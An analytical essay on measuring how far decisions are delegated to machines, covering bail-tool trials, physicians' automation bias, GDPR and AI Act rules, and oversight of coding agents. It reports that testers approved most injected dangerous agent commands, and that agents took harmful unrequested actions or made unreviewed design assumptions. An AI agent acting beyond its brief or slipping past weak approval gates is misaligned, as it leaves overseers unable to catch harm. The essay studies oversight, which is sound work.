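**Influence = P(outcome | machine says yes) − P(outcome | machine says no)**

Here P(outcome | machine says yes) is the chance of the outcome when the machine's answer is yes, and the experimenter assigns the answers at random. An influence of 0 means the answer makes no difference on average, and an influence of 1, or 100 percentage points, means the answer determines the outcome in every case.

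The random assignment is essential. A reasonably good program gives a yes mostly to strong candidates, whom a manager would have preferred anyway. If candidates given a yes do better than those given a no, the manager may be following the program, or both may be favouring strong candidates. Random assignment makes the two groups of candidates alike, so only the program's answer can explain a difference in what happens to them.

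People often use the agreement rate instead, which is the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the machine's output. It is easy to calculate from ordinary records but can be badly misleading. Suppose an insurer's program recommends whether to pay each of 1,000 claims, of which 900 are plainly valid and 100 are doubtful. One clerk never looks at the recommendations. The program and the clerk both approve the 900 valid claims and happen to agree on 50 of the doubtful ones, so their agreement rate is 95% even though the program has no influence on the clerk.

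A second clerk also approves every plainly valid claim regardless of the program, but copies the recommendation whenever a claim is doubtful. This clerk has in effect delegated every decision that required any thought, yet the agreement rate is 100%, only slightly higher than for the clerk who ignores the program. If recommendations were assigned at random, the program's influence would be 0 on the valid claims and 100 points on the doubtful ones, an average of 10 points across all claims. That average makes the influence look modest until one separates the doubtful claims from the valid ones.

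*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge must decide whether to release an arrested person on a signature or demand cash bail. A risk assessment tool recommended one or the other in every case, and chance determined whether the judge saw the recommendation. The decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and in about 70% when the judge did not. Showing it therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0, so the 75.5% match rate does not mean that the tool was making three quarters of the decisions.

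The trial's counts also show what goes wrong without a comparison group:

| | Judge demands cash bail when the tool recommends it | Judge demands cash bail when the tool recommends release | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge sees the recommendation | 52% | 11% | 40 points |
| Judge does not see it | 43% | 15% | 28 points |

The tool's influence accounts for roughly 12 points of the 40-point difference in the top row. The rest also appears in the bottom row, where the tool could not have influenced the judge, because judge and tool were responding to the same facts about the same people. An analyst who had only the top row might attribute the whole difference to the tool. The 12-point figure is only a rough estimate of influence as defined above, since the trial randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation, but not what it recommended. The figure adds the effect of recommending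 bail in one set of cases to the effect of recommending release in another.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a related calculation for experiments in which one group of people gets AI advice and a control group does not. For each case, it compares the actual change in decisions with the most that the advice could have changed, which is the share of the control group that disagreed with the AI. The same can be done for the bail trial. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge deciding without it chose release in 57% of cases. Seeing the recommendation shifted 8 percentage points from release to cash bail, or about one in seven of the decisions that it could have changed. The calculation leaves out cases in which person and machine would have agreed anyway because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance on advice from a case in which the person's first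 decision already matched it.

Experimenters can rarely assign the machine's answers at random in live cases. A bank, for example, should not refuse mortgages at random to test whether its analysts are paying attention. Withholding the output from some cases, as in Dane County, is usually more acceptable because a person still decides each case on its merits. Experimenters can also give staff closed cases with altered recommendations. They have to make few alterations, however, because if half the recommendations are absurd, staff will stop trusting the program and its measured influence will be lower than in normal work. For the municipality's shortlisting meeting, they could swap candidates with nearly equal scores in a set of past rankings and see whether the shortlist changes accordingly.

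A tool's influence can also change as people get used to it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise individual cases from trials that randomise decision-makers. If a judge sees the tool's recommendations on some days and not on others, the judge may learn how it treats certain cases and apply that on the days without it. Comparing the two sets of days would then understate the tool's influence. Randomising by judge avoids this problem but requires many more judges.

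No experiment is needed when nobody acts after the machine. If a rejection by the program always ends an application, for example, one can see that by examining the pipeline.

The measured influence of a program depends heavily on which outcome is chosen. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, suppose that chance picks the 50 whom the program passes on and that the manager still hires five of them. Applicants who are passed on then have a 10% chance of a job, and the rest have none, so the program's influence on being hired is 10 percentage points. Its influence on whether a person considers the application at all is 100 points. Both figures are correct, but an applicant who wants to contest a rejection needs the second one. Whenever few cases can succeed, the machine's influence on success will look small, even if its rejections are final.

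There are other ways to divide an outcome between person and machine. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory, and measures the human's share by how uncertain the result remains once we know what the automation did:

**Human share = uncertainty remaining after the machine's output ÷ uncertainty beforehand**

Before the program runs, the uncertainty about whether an applicant will get the job is about 0.045 bits, which is low because nearly everyone is rejected. No uncertainty remains if the program rejects the applicant, but much remains if it passes them, because the manager can still hire or reject them. Averaged over all applicants, about 0.023 bits remain, so the manager's share is roughly 52%.

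This is a defensible summary of how much the person and the program each contribute to sorting the applicants. It is less helpful for finding the delegated decision, because "52% human" suggests that they share the work on each case, when no person reviews 950 of the applicants.

### Where does one decision end and the next begin?

Two careful analysts could follow the whole procedure and still produce different lists, because nothing in a pipeline marks where one decision ends and the next begins. Brännström and colleagues can accurately describe the recruitment tool as a single step that turns candidates into scored candidates, as three steps (a filter, an interview and an evaluation), or as ten smaller operations.

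Davis and Schwemer illustrate the same difficulty for lawyers with a diagram of a simple process in which a program analyses data, the analysis produces a score, and a person makes a final decision based on the score. They write "Decision?" beside each step. They quote the legal scholar Lee Bygrave, who separates a decision from the stages that "prepare, support, complement or head off decision making". This is a natural way to use the word, but it would exclude steps that the search is supposed to find, such as a program heading off a manager's decision by removing an applicant before the manager can consider them.

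The freedom to divide a process differently can also be abused. Suppose the company replaces its screening program with three modules that reduce 1,000 applicants to 400, then to 150, and then to 50. The vendor can present each module as a modest piece of preselection, because none of them rejects close to 95% of the people it handles. The European Commission's draft guidelines address this by treating several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The guidelines extend this principle to AI agents that work together.

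Counting cases instead of steps gives some protection against this problem. However finely an analyst divides the screening, 950 people are rejected without anyone reading their applications. The count does change if the analyst merges human steps with machine steps. Someone who describes everything before the interviews as "shortlisting by the recruitment team with AI support" could claim human involvement in all 1,000 cases. A sensible rule is therefore to start a new step wherever a case can leave the pipeline and wherever it passes between a person and a machine. Finer divisions are optional. They can help a vendor find a faulty module, but an applicant mainly wants to know at which stage they were eliminated and whether anyone had read their application by then.

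It is uncertain how often independent analysts would agree, even with this rule. The ICO and the employers it contacted were looking at the same pipelines, yet in many cases they seem to have disagreed about whether a person was meaningfully involved. Employers benefit from the answer that spares them extra legal duties, so two neutral analysts would probably agree more often. They could still disagree about what counts as looking at a case. If a recruiter spends four seconds on each rejected application, a strict analyst would call those cases unseen, even though the recruiter technically saw them. An influence experiment could help settle this by showing whether the recruiter's brief review ever changes the result.

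In *Is That Your Final Decision?*, Binns and Veale argue that courts and regulators will struggle to derive clear, fair and consistent interpretations of Article 22 for many realistic multi-stage processes. One difficulty is that Article 22 applies its protections to "a decision", so a court has to determine whether a particular step is one. Someone who is only describing a system has an easier task, and can report that the manager decides who gets the five jobs and the program decides who gets the 50 interviews.

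## If a person must approve, who has decided?

Users can set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to ask for permission before it runs a command. With this approval gate, the user formally makes every decision. An experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026 measured how often people at such a gate stop something dangerous.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment where the agent asked for permission as it normally would. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study was measuring.

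They blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases out of 1,053, or 13.6%. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Anthropic's published counts are enough to work out how the two sets of results overlap:

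| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier stopped alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it let through. They caught six, which suggests that the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. A person who reviews what an automated check has already passed may therefore add less protection than the 13.6% figure implies.

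The same numbers can be used to estimate the agent's influence roughly. A dangerous command would have run about 86% of the time if the agent proposed it, and presumably never if the agent did not. The agent's proposal therefore raised the chance that a dangerous command would run by about 86 percentage points, even though a person had to approve each one.

Testers also did worse as their sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. The classifier's rate did not change. Tiredness and habit are the obvious explanations, and a working developer can face dozens or hundreds of requests in a day. Some of the decline may also reflect which testers saw the dangerous command late. Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose when the command would appear, and if people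 who click quickly get through more requests, they would be over-represented among the late cases.

There are reasons to be careful with these results. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the figures in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its subscribers. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer responsible for a company's customer database might read more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and these commands were meant to be clearly dangerous. Subtler ones would probably have got past more people.

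A more serious gap is that Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the classifier blocked in the experiment. A classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones but be useless. Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, saw at least one block in about 10% of its sessions, but that figure does not show how many of the blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic also has weaker evidence from real work that supports the same conclusion. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes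 to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the experiment if such reviews are rare enough for people to pay attention to each one.

### Why the approval rate is the wrong number

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, though it accepts that most of the requests are probably harmless. Many users may well be clicking by reflex, but the approval rate is poor evidence that they are.

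Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests and that ten of them would do harm. Four reviewers handle them in different ways:

| What the reviewer does | Approval rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% |
| Refuses the ten harmful requests and nothing else | 99% | 100% |
| Refuses 30 requests at random | 97% | 3% on average |
| Refuses the ten harmful requests and 20 harmless ones | 97% | 100% |

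The *detection rate* is the share of the machine's harmful errors that a reviewer catches. The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, but one stops every harmful request and the other stops almost none. The approval rates of the best and worst reviewers in the table differ by only one percentage point.

This happens whenever harmful requests are rare. If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, then:

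**Approval rate = 1 − (p × d) − ((1 − p) × f)**

When *p* is 1%, raising the detection rate from 0% to 100% lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. Refusing one more harmless request in every hundred lowers it by almost as much. The approval rate therefore mostly measures how often people refuse harmless requests, which they may do because they would have done the job differently. The agreement rate between an insurance clerk and a program had a similar weakness, because most of the claims were easy.

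The detection rate also shows how much harm gets through, which is what an overseer usually cares about. The share of all requests that are harmful and still go ahead is *p* × (1 − *d*). At the testers' detection rate of 13.6%, between eight and nine of every ten harmful requests would go ahead.

Organisations seldom know their detection rate because they can't calculate it from ordinary records. A log shows which errors reviewers caught, but the errors they missed look the same as correct approvals until something breaks or somebody complains. The usual solution is to plant errors, as the vendor did. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) recommends that executives who claim human oversight as a safeguard add known errors to the reviewers' work and measure how many they catch. Neely is an AI governance consultant giving an opinion, but the arithmetic supports the advice.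 Because reviewers could catch every error by rejecting everything, the organisation should also record how many correct outputs they reject.

### Doctors and a failing AI

The testers faced one dangerous request among many routine ones, and people are generally bad at spotting rare events. People might do better when errors are common, when they have the expertise to recognise them and when they can examine the evidence themselves. A study published in November 2026 tested physicians under roughly these conditions.

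In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave 48 physicians 40 recorded heart sounds to classify as normal or abnormal, with recommendations from an AI. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations to become less reliable in each block of ten recordings. The recommendations were right nine times in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and never in the fourth.

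The physicians' accuracy fell with it, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so a physician could be right only by overruling it. The 58% is therefore also the rate at which physicians detected the AI's errors. It is far higher than the software testers' 13.6%, but tossing a coin for each recording would have given about 50%.

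The AI gave a wrong answer for 20 of the 40 recordings, but only six of the physicians mentioned afterwards that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said its reliability had declined.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, even when other evidence contradicts it. Schlicker and colleagues quote an older definition by Mosier and Skitka, in which people use automation as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information-seeking and processing". By this definition, people stop examining the evidence themselves, so a natural remedy is to ask for their own answer before they see the machine's. Researchers call this *cognitive forcing*.

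Half of the physicians listened to the recording, classified it, rated their confidence, saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. The other half saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. Schlicker and colleagues expected those who judged first to be better at overruling a bad recommendation. In the last block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

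This shows that judging first is not a dependable fix, but it does not establish that judging first makes people perform worse. Each group had only 24 physicians, their scores varied widely, and the gap in the last block is less than twice its standard error.

The physicians' first answers help to explain why. Their unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks, and from the second block onwards it was higher than their accuracy with the AI's help. Some physicians must have heard the recording, classified it correctly, and then given up the right answer when the AI disagreed, so failing to examine the recording cannot explain those errors.

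Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, which declined only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Physicians who repeatedly disagree with a system that is supposedly 96% accurate may take this as evidence that their own judgment is slipping. The researchers present this explanation as tentative, and the study was not designed to test it. It still identifies a limit of cognitive forcing, which ensures that a person forms an opinion but not that this opinion determines the final decision.

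Baum and Laux distinguish people who form a judgement independently of a system from people who form it through the system. In breast cancer screening, for example, a radiologist can weigh an AI's marks on the scan against a separate reading of the image and the patient's history. A second check derives much of its value from that independence. The heart-sound results suggest that someone can begin with an independent judgement and lose it within seconds of seeing the machine's answer.

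The physicians must also have made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct recommendations, because in the first block the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who used it were right only 81% of the time. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes the same tendency among doctors who prefer their own first impressions. Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight. The person and machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. The physicians failed to meet the first standard when the AI was good and the second when it was bad.

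The study has limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. The participants had no patient to examine or other test results to consult. The AI also deteriorated much faster than most real systems would, and always in the same order. A slower or subtler failure might be even harder to notice. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong, so nobody can tell how much of the result came from the AI's errors and how much from the mismatched pictures.

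### What a real decision needs

If a person's approval is to be a decision of their own, they need at least four things:

1. Information about the case that does not come only from the machine being checked.
2. Enough time to use it.
3. The competence to recognise a wrong answer.
4. The authority to refuse, without being punished for it.

Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises similar conditions for clinicians: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

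Information is probably the easiest condition to overlook, because a reviewer can seem to have plenty of it. A credit analyst who reads a program's summary of an applicant's finances can check whether the recommendation follows from the summary, but not whether the program left out a pension that starts in ten months. The heart-sound study met this condition by letting physicians replay each recording as often as they liked. A permission request that displays one command meets it less well, since the danger of deleting a folder depends on what is in it.

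Time and competence affect each other. An expert may see at a glance what a novice would miss after ten minutes, but a manager who knows this may give the expert ten times as many cases. Pay that rewards speed can also reduce the time spent on each case. McClune (2026), in *AI's human in the loop means you*, recounts a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. Some of what was officially human review had therefore been delegated to AI.

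Reviewers may lack authority formally or in practice. The German bank advisers who must follow a green light lack formal authority. Other reviewers may be entitled to refuse but expect trouble if they do, for instance because each refusal delays a project or needs a written justification, while an approval needs only a click. McClune argues that workplaces tend to penalise the person whom the law expects to override the system. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2019), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, advised that reviewers should be able to override an AI system and be confident that nobody will penalise them for it.

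These conditions are necessary, or nearly so, but meeting them does not guarantee that the person really decides. The physicians could hear the evidence themselves, were free to replay it, classified it better alone than with a failing AI, and were allowed to disagree with the AI, yet many still deferred to it. An auditor can check the four conditions by reading job descriptions and watching people work, but also needs a detection rate to find out whether the person is actually deciding.

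### When a score is already a decision

The same question arises in law, usually without such measurements. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions with serious effects on people if they are "based solely on automated processing". An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, connects Article 22 with an €825 million fine for Uber.

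If the word "solely" is read literally, a company could avoid the article by having an employee click "approve" at the end of an automated process. The SCHUFA case, named after the German credit agency, dealt with a related way to avoid it, in which one company produces a score and another acts on it.

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), concerned a woman whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information about her from Schufa. She asked Schufa for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she said were wrong. Schufa gave her the score and explained in general terms how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers, not Schufa, made the actual decisions.

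The court held that Article 22 applies only when there is a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Schufa's scoring was plainly automated. The court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and it found the effects significant because of what lenders did with the result. Its test is whether a third party "draws strongly" on the score to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person.

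The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa would not have to explain its scoring to the applicant under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to, but generally couldn't, because it does not know how Schufa arrived at the score. Treating the score as Schufa's decision puts the duty to explain on the company that knows how the score was produced. It also means that such scoring is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

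The judgment helps locate delegated decisions because the court looked past the last step in the process. But classifying the score as a decision was open to dispute. According to Verfassungsblog, whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether Schufa produced it automatically, and the court settled whether it was a decision by relying on the German court's account of how lenders behave.

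According to that account, a low score nearly always leads to refusal, but this does not quite measure the score's influence. A bank that ignored the scores might still refuse most of the same people because of debts it can see in its own records. The CJEU does not establish the facts in references of this kind, so it had little reason to ask how lenders would have decided without the score. It also did not say at what percentage a lender begins to draw "strongly" on a score.

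As a result, the same score can be a decision when it goes to one bank and advice when it goes to another, and Schufa's legal position depends on how its customers use the score. In the German banks with the traffic lights, the score is one of several inputs to the software, so a court would need to know how often the score alone turns a light red.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The definition comes from section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D and has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as their reliability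 or finances.

A token click therefore does not make a decision human. But the Act is more permissive about automated decisions, restricting them mainly where they use sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin. In most other cases an organisation may automate the decision if it tells people about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

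Human intervention, one of these safeguards, comes after the machine's decision and is easy to confuse with human involvement in making that decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services by the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, separates two roles of human review. One determines whether a decision was solely automated, and the other is a duty that follows if it was. Even if a person reads an appeal carefully, the original refusal was still automated, and the review helps only applicants who appeal.

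The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government specify by regulation which cases do or do not have meaningful human involvement. In March, the ICO published draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which will inform a statutory code of practice. The code still seemed some way off in November, when Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026) carried an article on what to expect from it. The ICO's (2026) impact assessment for the draft guidance mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

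The ICO's 2019 advice gives a better idea of what might fail the test. It warned that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is essential because routine agreement alone proves little. Planting errors and measuring how many a reviewer catches would be one of the few ways to show genuine assessment that the reviewer could not pass just by keeping each file open longer.

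The same section of the Act sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. It treats a decision as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to "accept, reject or influence the decision". A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an official had that opportunity but never used it. Under the ordinary UK test, the official's involvement would have to be meaningful. Involvement by most of the software testers would also be enough under the weaker test, if it applied to them.

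None of these rules covers Claude Code's permission requests. Data protection law identifies delegated decisions only where they significantly affect someone whose data a system processes, and a command that deletes files is not normally a decision about a person. The law does not cover a coding agent that wipes a company's database, however little attention the approver paid.

### What the EU AI Act adds

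Under the EU's AI Act, a system's influence on decisions helps determine whether it counts as high-risk in sensitive areas such as recruitment and credit assessment. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence a decision's outcome. The exemption covers systems that carry out a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system that profiles people in these areas is always high-risk.

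"Materially influence" is close to what an experiment would measure, but the developer has to apply the test before selling the product. Nobody has used the product in a real office yet, so there is no influence to measure, and the developer has to judge from the intended use.

Article 14 requires developers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26(2), organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, adds that overseers should neither dismiss AI outputs by reflex nor accept them blindly. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* gives the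 example of prostate scans, where the user should send the case to a radiologist and record the reason if the image is poor or the output does not fit it.

Baum and Laux point out that Article 14 of the EU AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR make different demands. Lawyers commonly read Article 22 as requiring a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires someone who is prepared and able to correct a system that would otherwise carry on. A company could satisfy one article and not the other. A clerk who must sign every loan refusal but can't understand the scores provides the approval but is a poor overseer. A well-trained supervisor who can halt an automated lending system may be a good overseer, yet the system still makes the individual refusals.

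These duties do not apply yet. The requirements for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

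Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate, and requiring that people be able to remain aware of automation bias may achieve little by itself. The physicians were free to disregard the AI, and those who judged first had just written down a different answer. Regulators could reasonably hesitate to set a single minimum, since missing one error in ten might be tolerable in sorting job applications and unacceptable in reading heart sounds. But unless someone measures detection, a hospital could meet every formal requirement with overseers who notice a failing system about as often as these physicians did.

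## Which decisions do developers hand to coding agents?

A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands until it has made the change that somebody asked for. Whether a command may run is only one of the choices along the way. Suppose that a developer at an online shop types "let customers change their delivery address after ordering". At least seven decisions lie between that sentence and the first customer who uses the feature:

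| Decision point | The choice in this example | What happens if no person acts |
|---|---|---|
| What the request means | Can customers change the address after the parcel has left? | The agent picks an interpretation, or stops to ask |
| Which approach to take | Edit the order, or cancel it and create a new one? | The agent picks, unless the developer wants to see a plan first |
| Which files and services to touch | Should the change reach the courier's system? | The agent picks, within its permissions |
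| Whether a command may run | May the agent alter the table of orders? | The command waits, or an automated check settles it |
| Whether the work is finished | Does it matter that nobody tested a change of country, which alters the tax? | The agent reports that it is done |
| Whether to merge | Does the change join the shop's main code? | The change usually waits |
| Whether to deploy | Do customers get the new version now? | Some projects release every merged change automatically |

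Developers usually submit finished work as a *pull request*, a proposal to add a set of changes to a project's shared code. *Merging* the pull request means accepting the changes, and *deploying* them means putting them into live use. The order in the table is typical but not fixed. For example, an agent that discovers halfway through that the courier won't accept new addresses has to go back and choose another approach.

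### What to do and how to do it

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes close to measuring who makes these decisions. Anthropic had a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute every decision to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. If a session contained equal numbers of both, a single overall score would put the user's share at 45% and hide this difference.

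The length of a run carries some information about who is deciding. Claude took about eight actions per instruction when the user made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. But instructions from users who seemed expert at the task led to longer runs than instructions from novices (about 12 actions compared with five), and one sign of expertise was how precisely the user framed the instructions. A long run can therefore mean either that the user left many decisions open or that they specified the job well.

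The 70% figure probably overstates the users' share of decisions. The model could attribute only the decisions it identified, and if the agent silently assumes that a customer may redirect a parcel already on its way, the transcript may contain nothing that looks like a decision. The percentages also weight every decision equally, and Anthropic left out sessions that run without a user present.

Developers' views on who should do the planning have shifted. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) first studied the writings of four prominent programmers who adopted agents early, in 2025, and kept planning to themselves. They then surveyed 242 people, 171 of them users of coding agents, who generally treated planning as a job for the developer and the agent together. Nearly all of them still held the developer accountable for the agent's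 mistakes. The sample was mostly German and not representative, though the German respondents answered much like the others.

Developers have a harder time controlling how an agent interprets a request, because few people state everything they want. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 11,579 programming sessions in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined it as they went. *The EPIC Framework for Spec-Driven Development* (2026) reports that agents often fill the gaps with their own assumptions. It describes a team that writes "must" in its instructions because an agent may treat "should" as optional. Developers can correct a wrong assumption when they refine a request, but only if the assumption is visible in something they look at.

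### Design choices that nobody requested

Some of the assumptions concern how the software is built. In *What Claude Code Actually Chooses*, Ong and Vikati (2026) gave Claude Code 2,430 open-ended prompts in real projects without naming any tool. Its most common choice was to build its own solution, which it did in 12 of 20 tool categories. When asked to add feature flags, which turn a feature on for some users and not others, it wrote a small system instead of recommending LaunchDarkly, a commercial service. That may be a good choice, but someone at the company then has to maintain the system, and the person who typed the prompt may not have known there was an alternative.

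*Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) describes three trials in which an agent received a full list of features but no guidance on structure. Each time, the agent chose a simple, flat structure and built a working system. A judge scored these systems at 5.08 on average, compared with 8.42 for systems built with guidance. Part of the score measured whether the system followed the guidance, which the agent in these trials had never seen, so the gap makes its systems look worse than they were.

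Developers can also influence a system's structure without realising it. *Conserved amount, negotiable placement* (2026) describes a finding by Konrad and colleagues that changing the wording of a prompt was enough to produce structurally different systems for the same task. They call this "vibe architecting", and argue that agents now make architectural decisions that nobody reviews as such. The results are not necessarily worse. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites a study of Java projects that found no change in the number of architectural "smells", or signs of poor structure, after the projects adopted agents. But it also cites evidence that passing tests is a poor indicator of whether a change respects a project's design, so a developer who checks only the tests would probably not notice the agent's design choices.

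*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) presents one remedy, an assistant that asks the programmer to settle design questions, keeps the answers in an editable record, and ties each answer to a specification of how the code should behave. The programmer and agent build an inventory of decisions as they work, so nobody has to predict them all beforehand. The extra questions deliberately slow the work to stop people from passively accepting a plan.

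### Plans, permissions and interruptions

Users rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans and 3% of its permission requests, which suggests that plans are where they most often change what the agent does. Some rejections will be matters of taste, so the difference does not prove that people catch more errors in plans. A plan for the shop might let customers change the address at any time, and the developer would see at once that this is wrong. The developer could tell much less about what the feature will do from a request to run a database command.

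The 97% approval rate for permission requests excludes actions that users had permitted in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line in June 2026 had written a rule that lets certain commands run without a permission request. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, so these broad rules set few limits in advance. It does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission requests.

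Developers say they judge an agent's permission requests by their consequences. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Almost all of these 107 were more willing to let an agent read than to grant it other permissions. 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56.1% would never give an agent full control of the machine. But only 47.7% said they read requests carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

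Salerno and colleagues also point out that a refusal can be ambiguous. A developer who refuses to let an agent delete a table may object to that command or to the approach that led to it. Those are separate decision points, and a yes-or-no prompt records an answer to only one of them.

As users gain experience, they seem to approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. In data Anthropic published in February 2026, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, where a turn is the stretch of work between an instruction and the agent's next stop. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but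 people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

Interrupting an agent is an unreliable way to stop a single command, because a deletion can take effect before anyone has read about it in the agent's output. It works better for changing the direction of the remaining work, which seems to be how developers use it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers about why they intervene. Respondents said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or changed more than requested (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

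The agent also stops by itself. A model sorted Claude Code's reasons in Anthropic's data as follows:

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

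Nearly half of these stops concerned the meaning of the request or the approach, which are the decisions users most often keep for themselves. But the agent chooses whether to ask the user or decide for itself. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which is at least the right tendency. We can't tell from the data how often it carried on when it should have asked.

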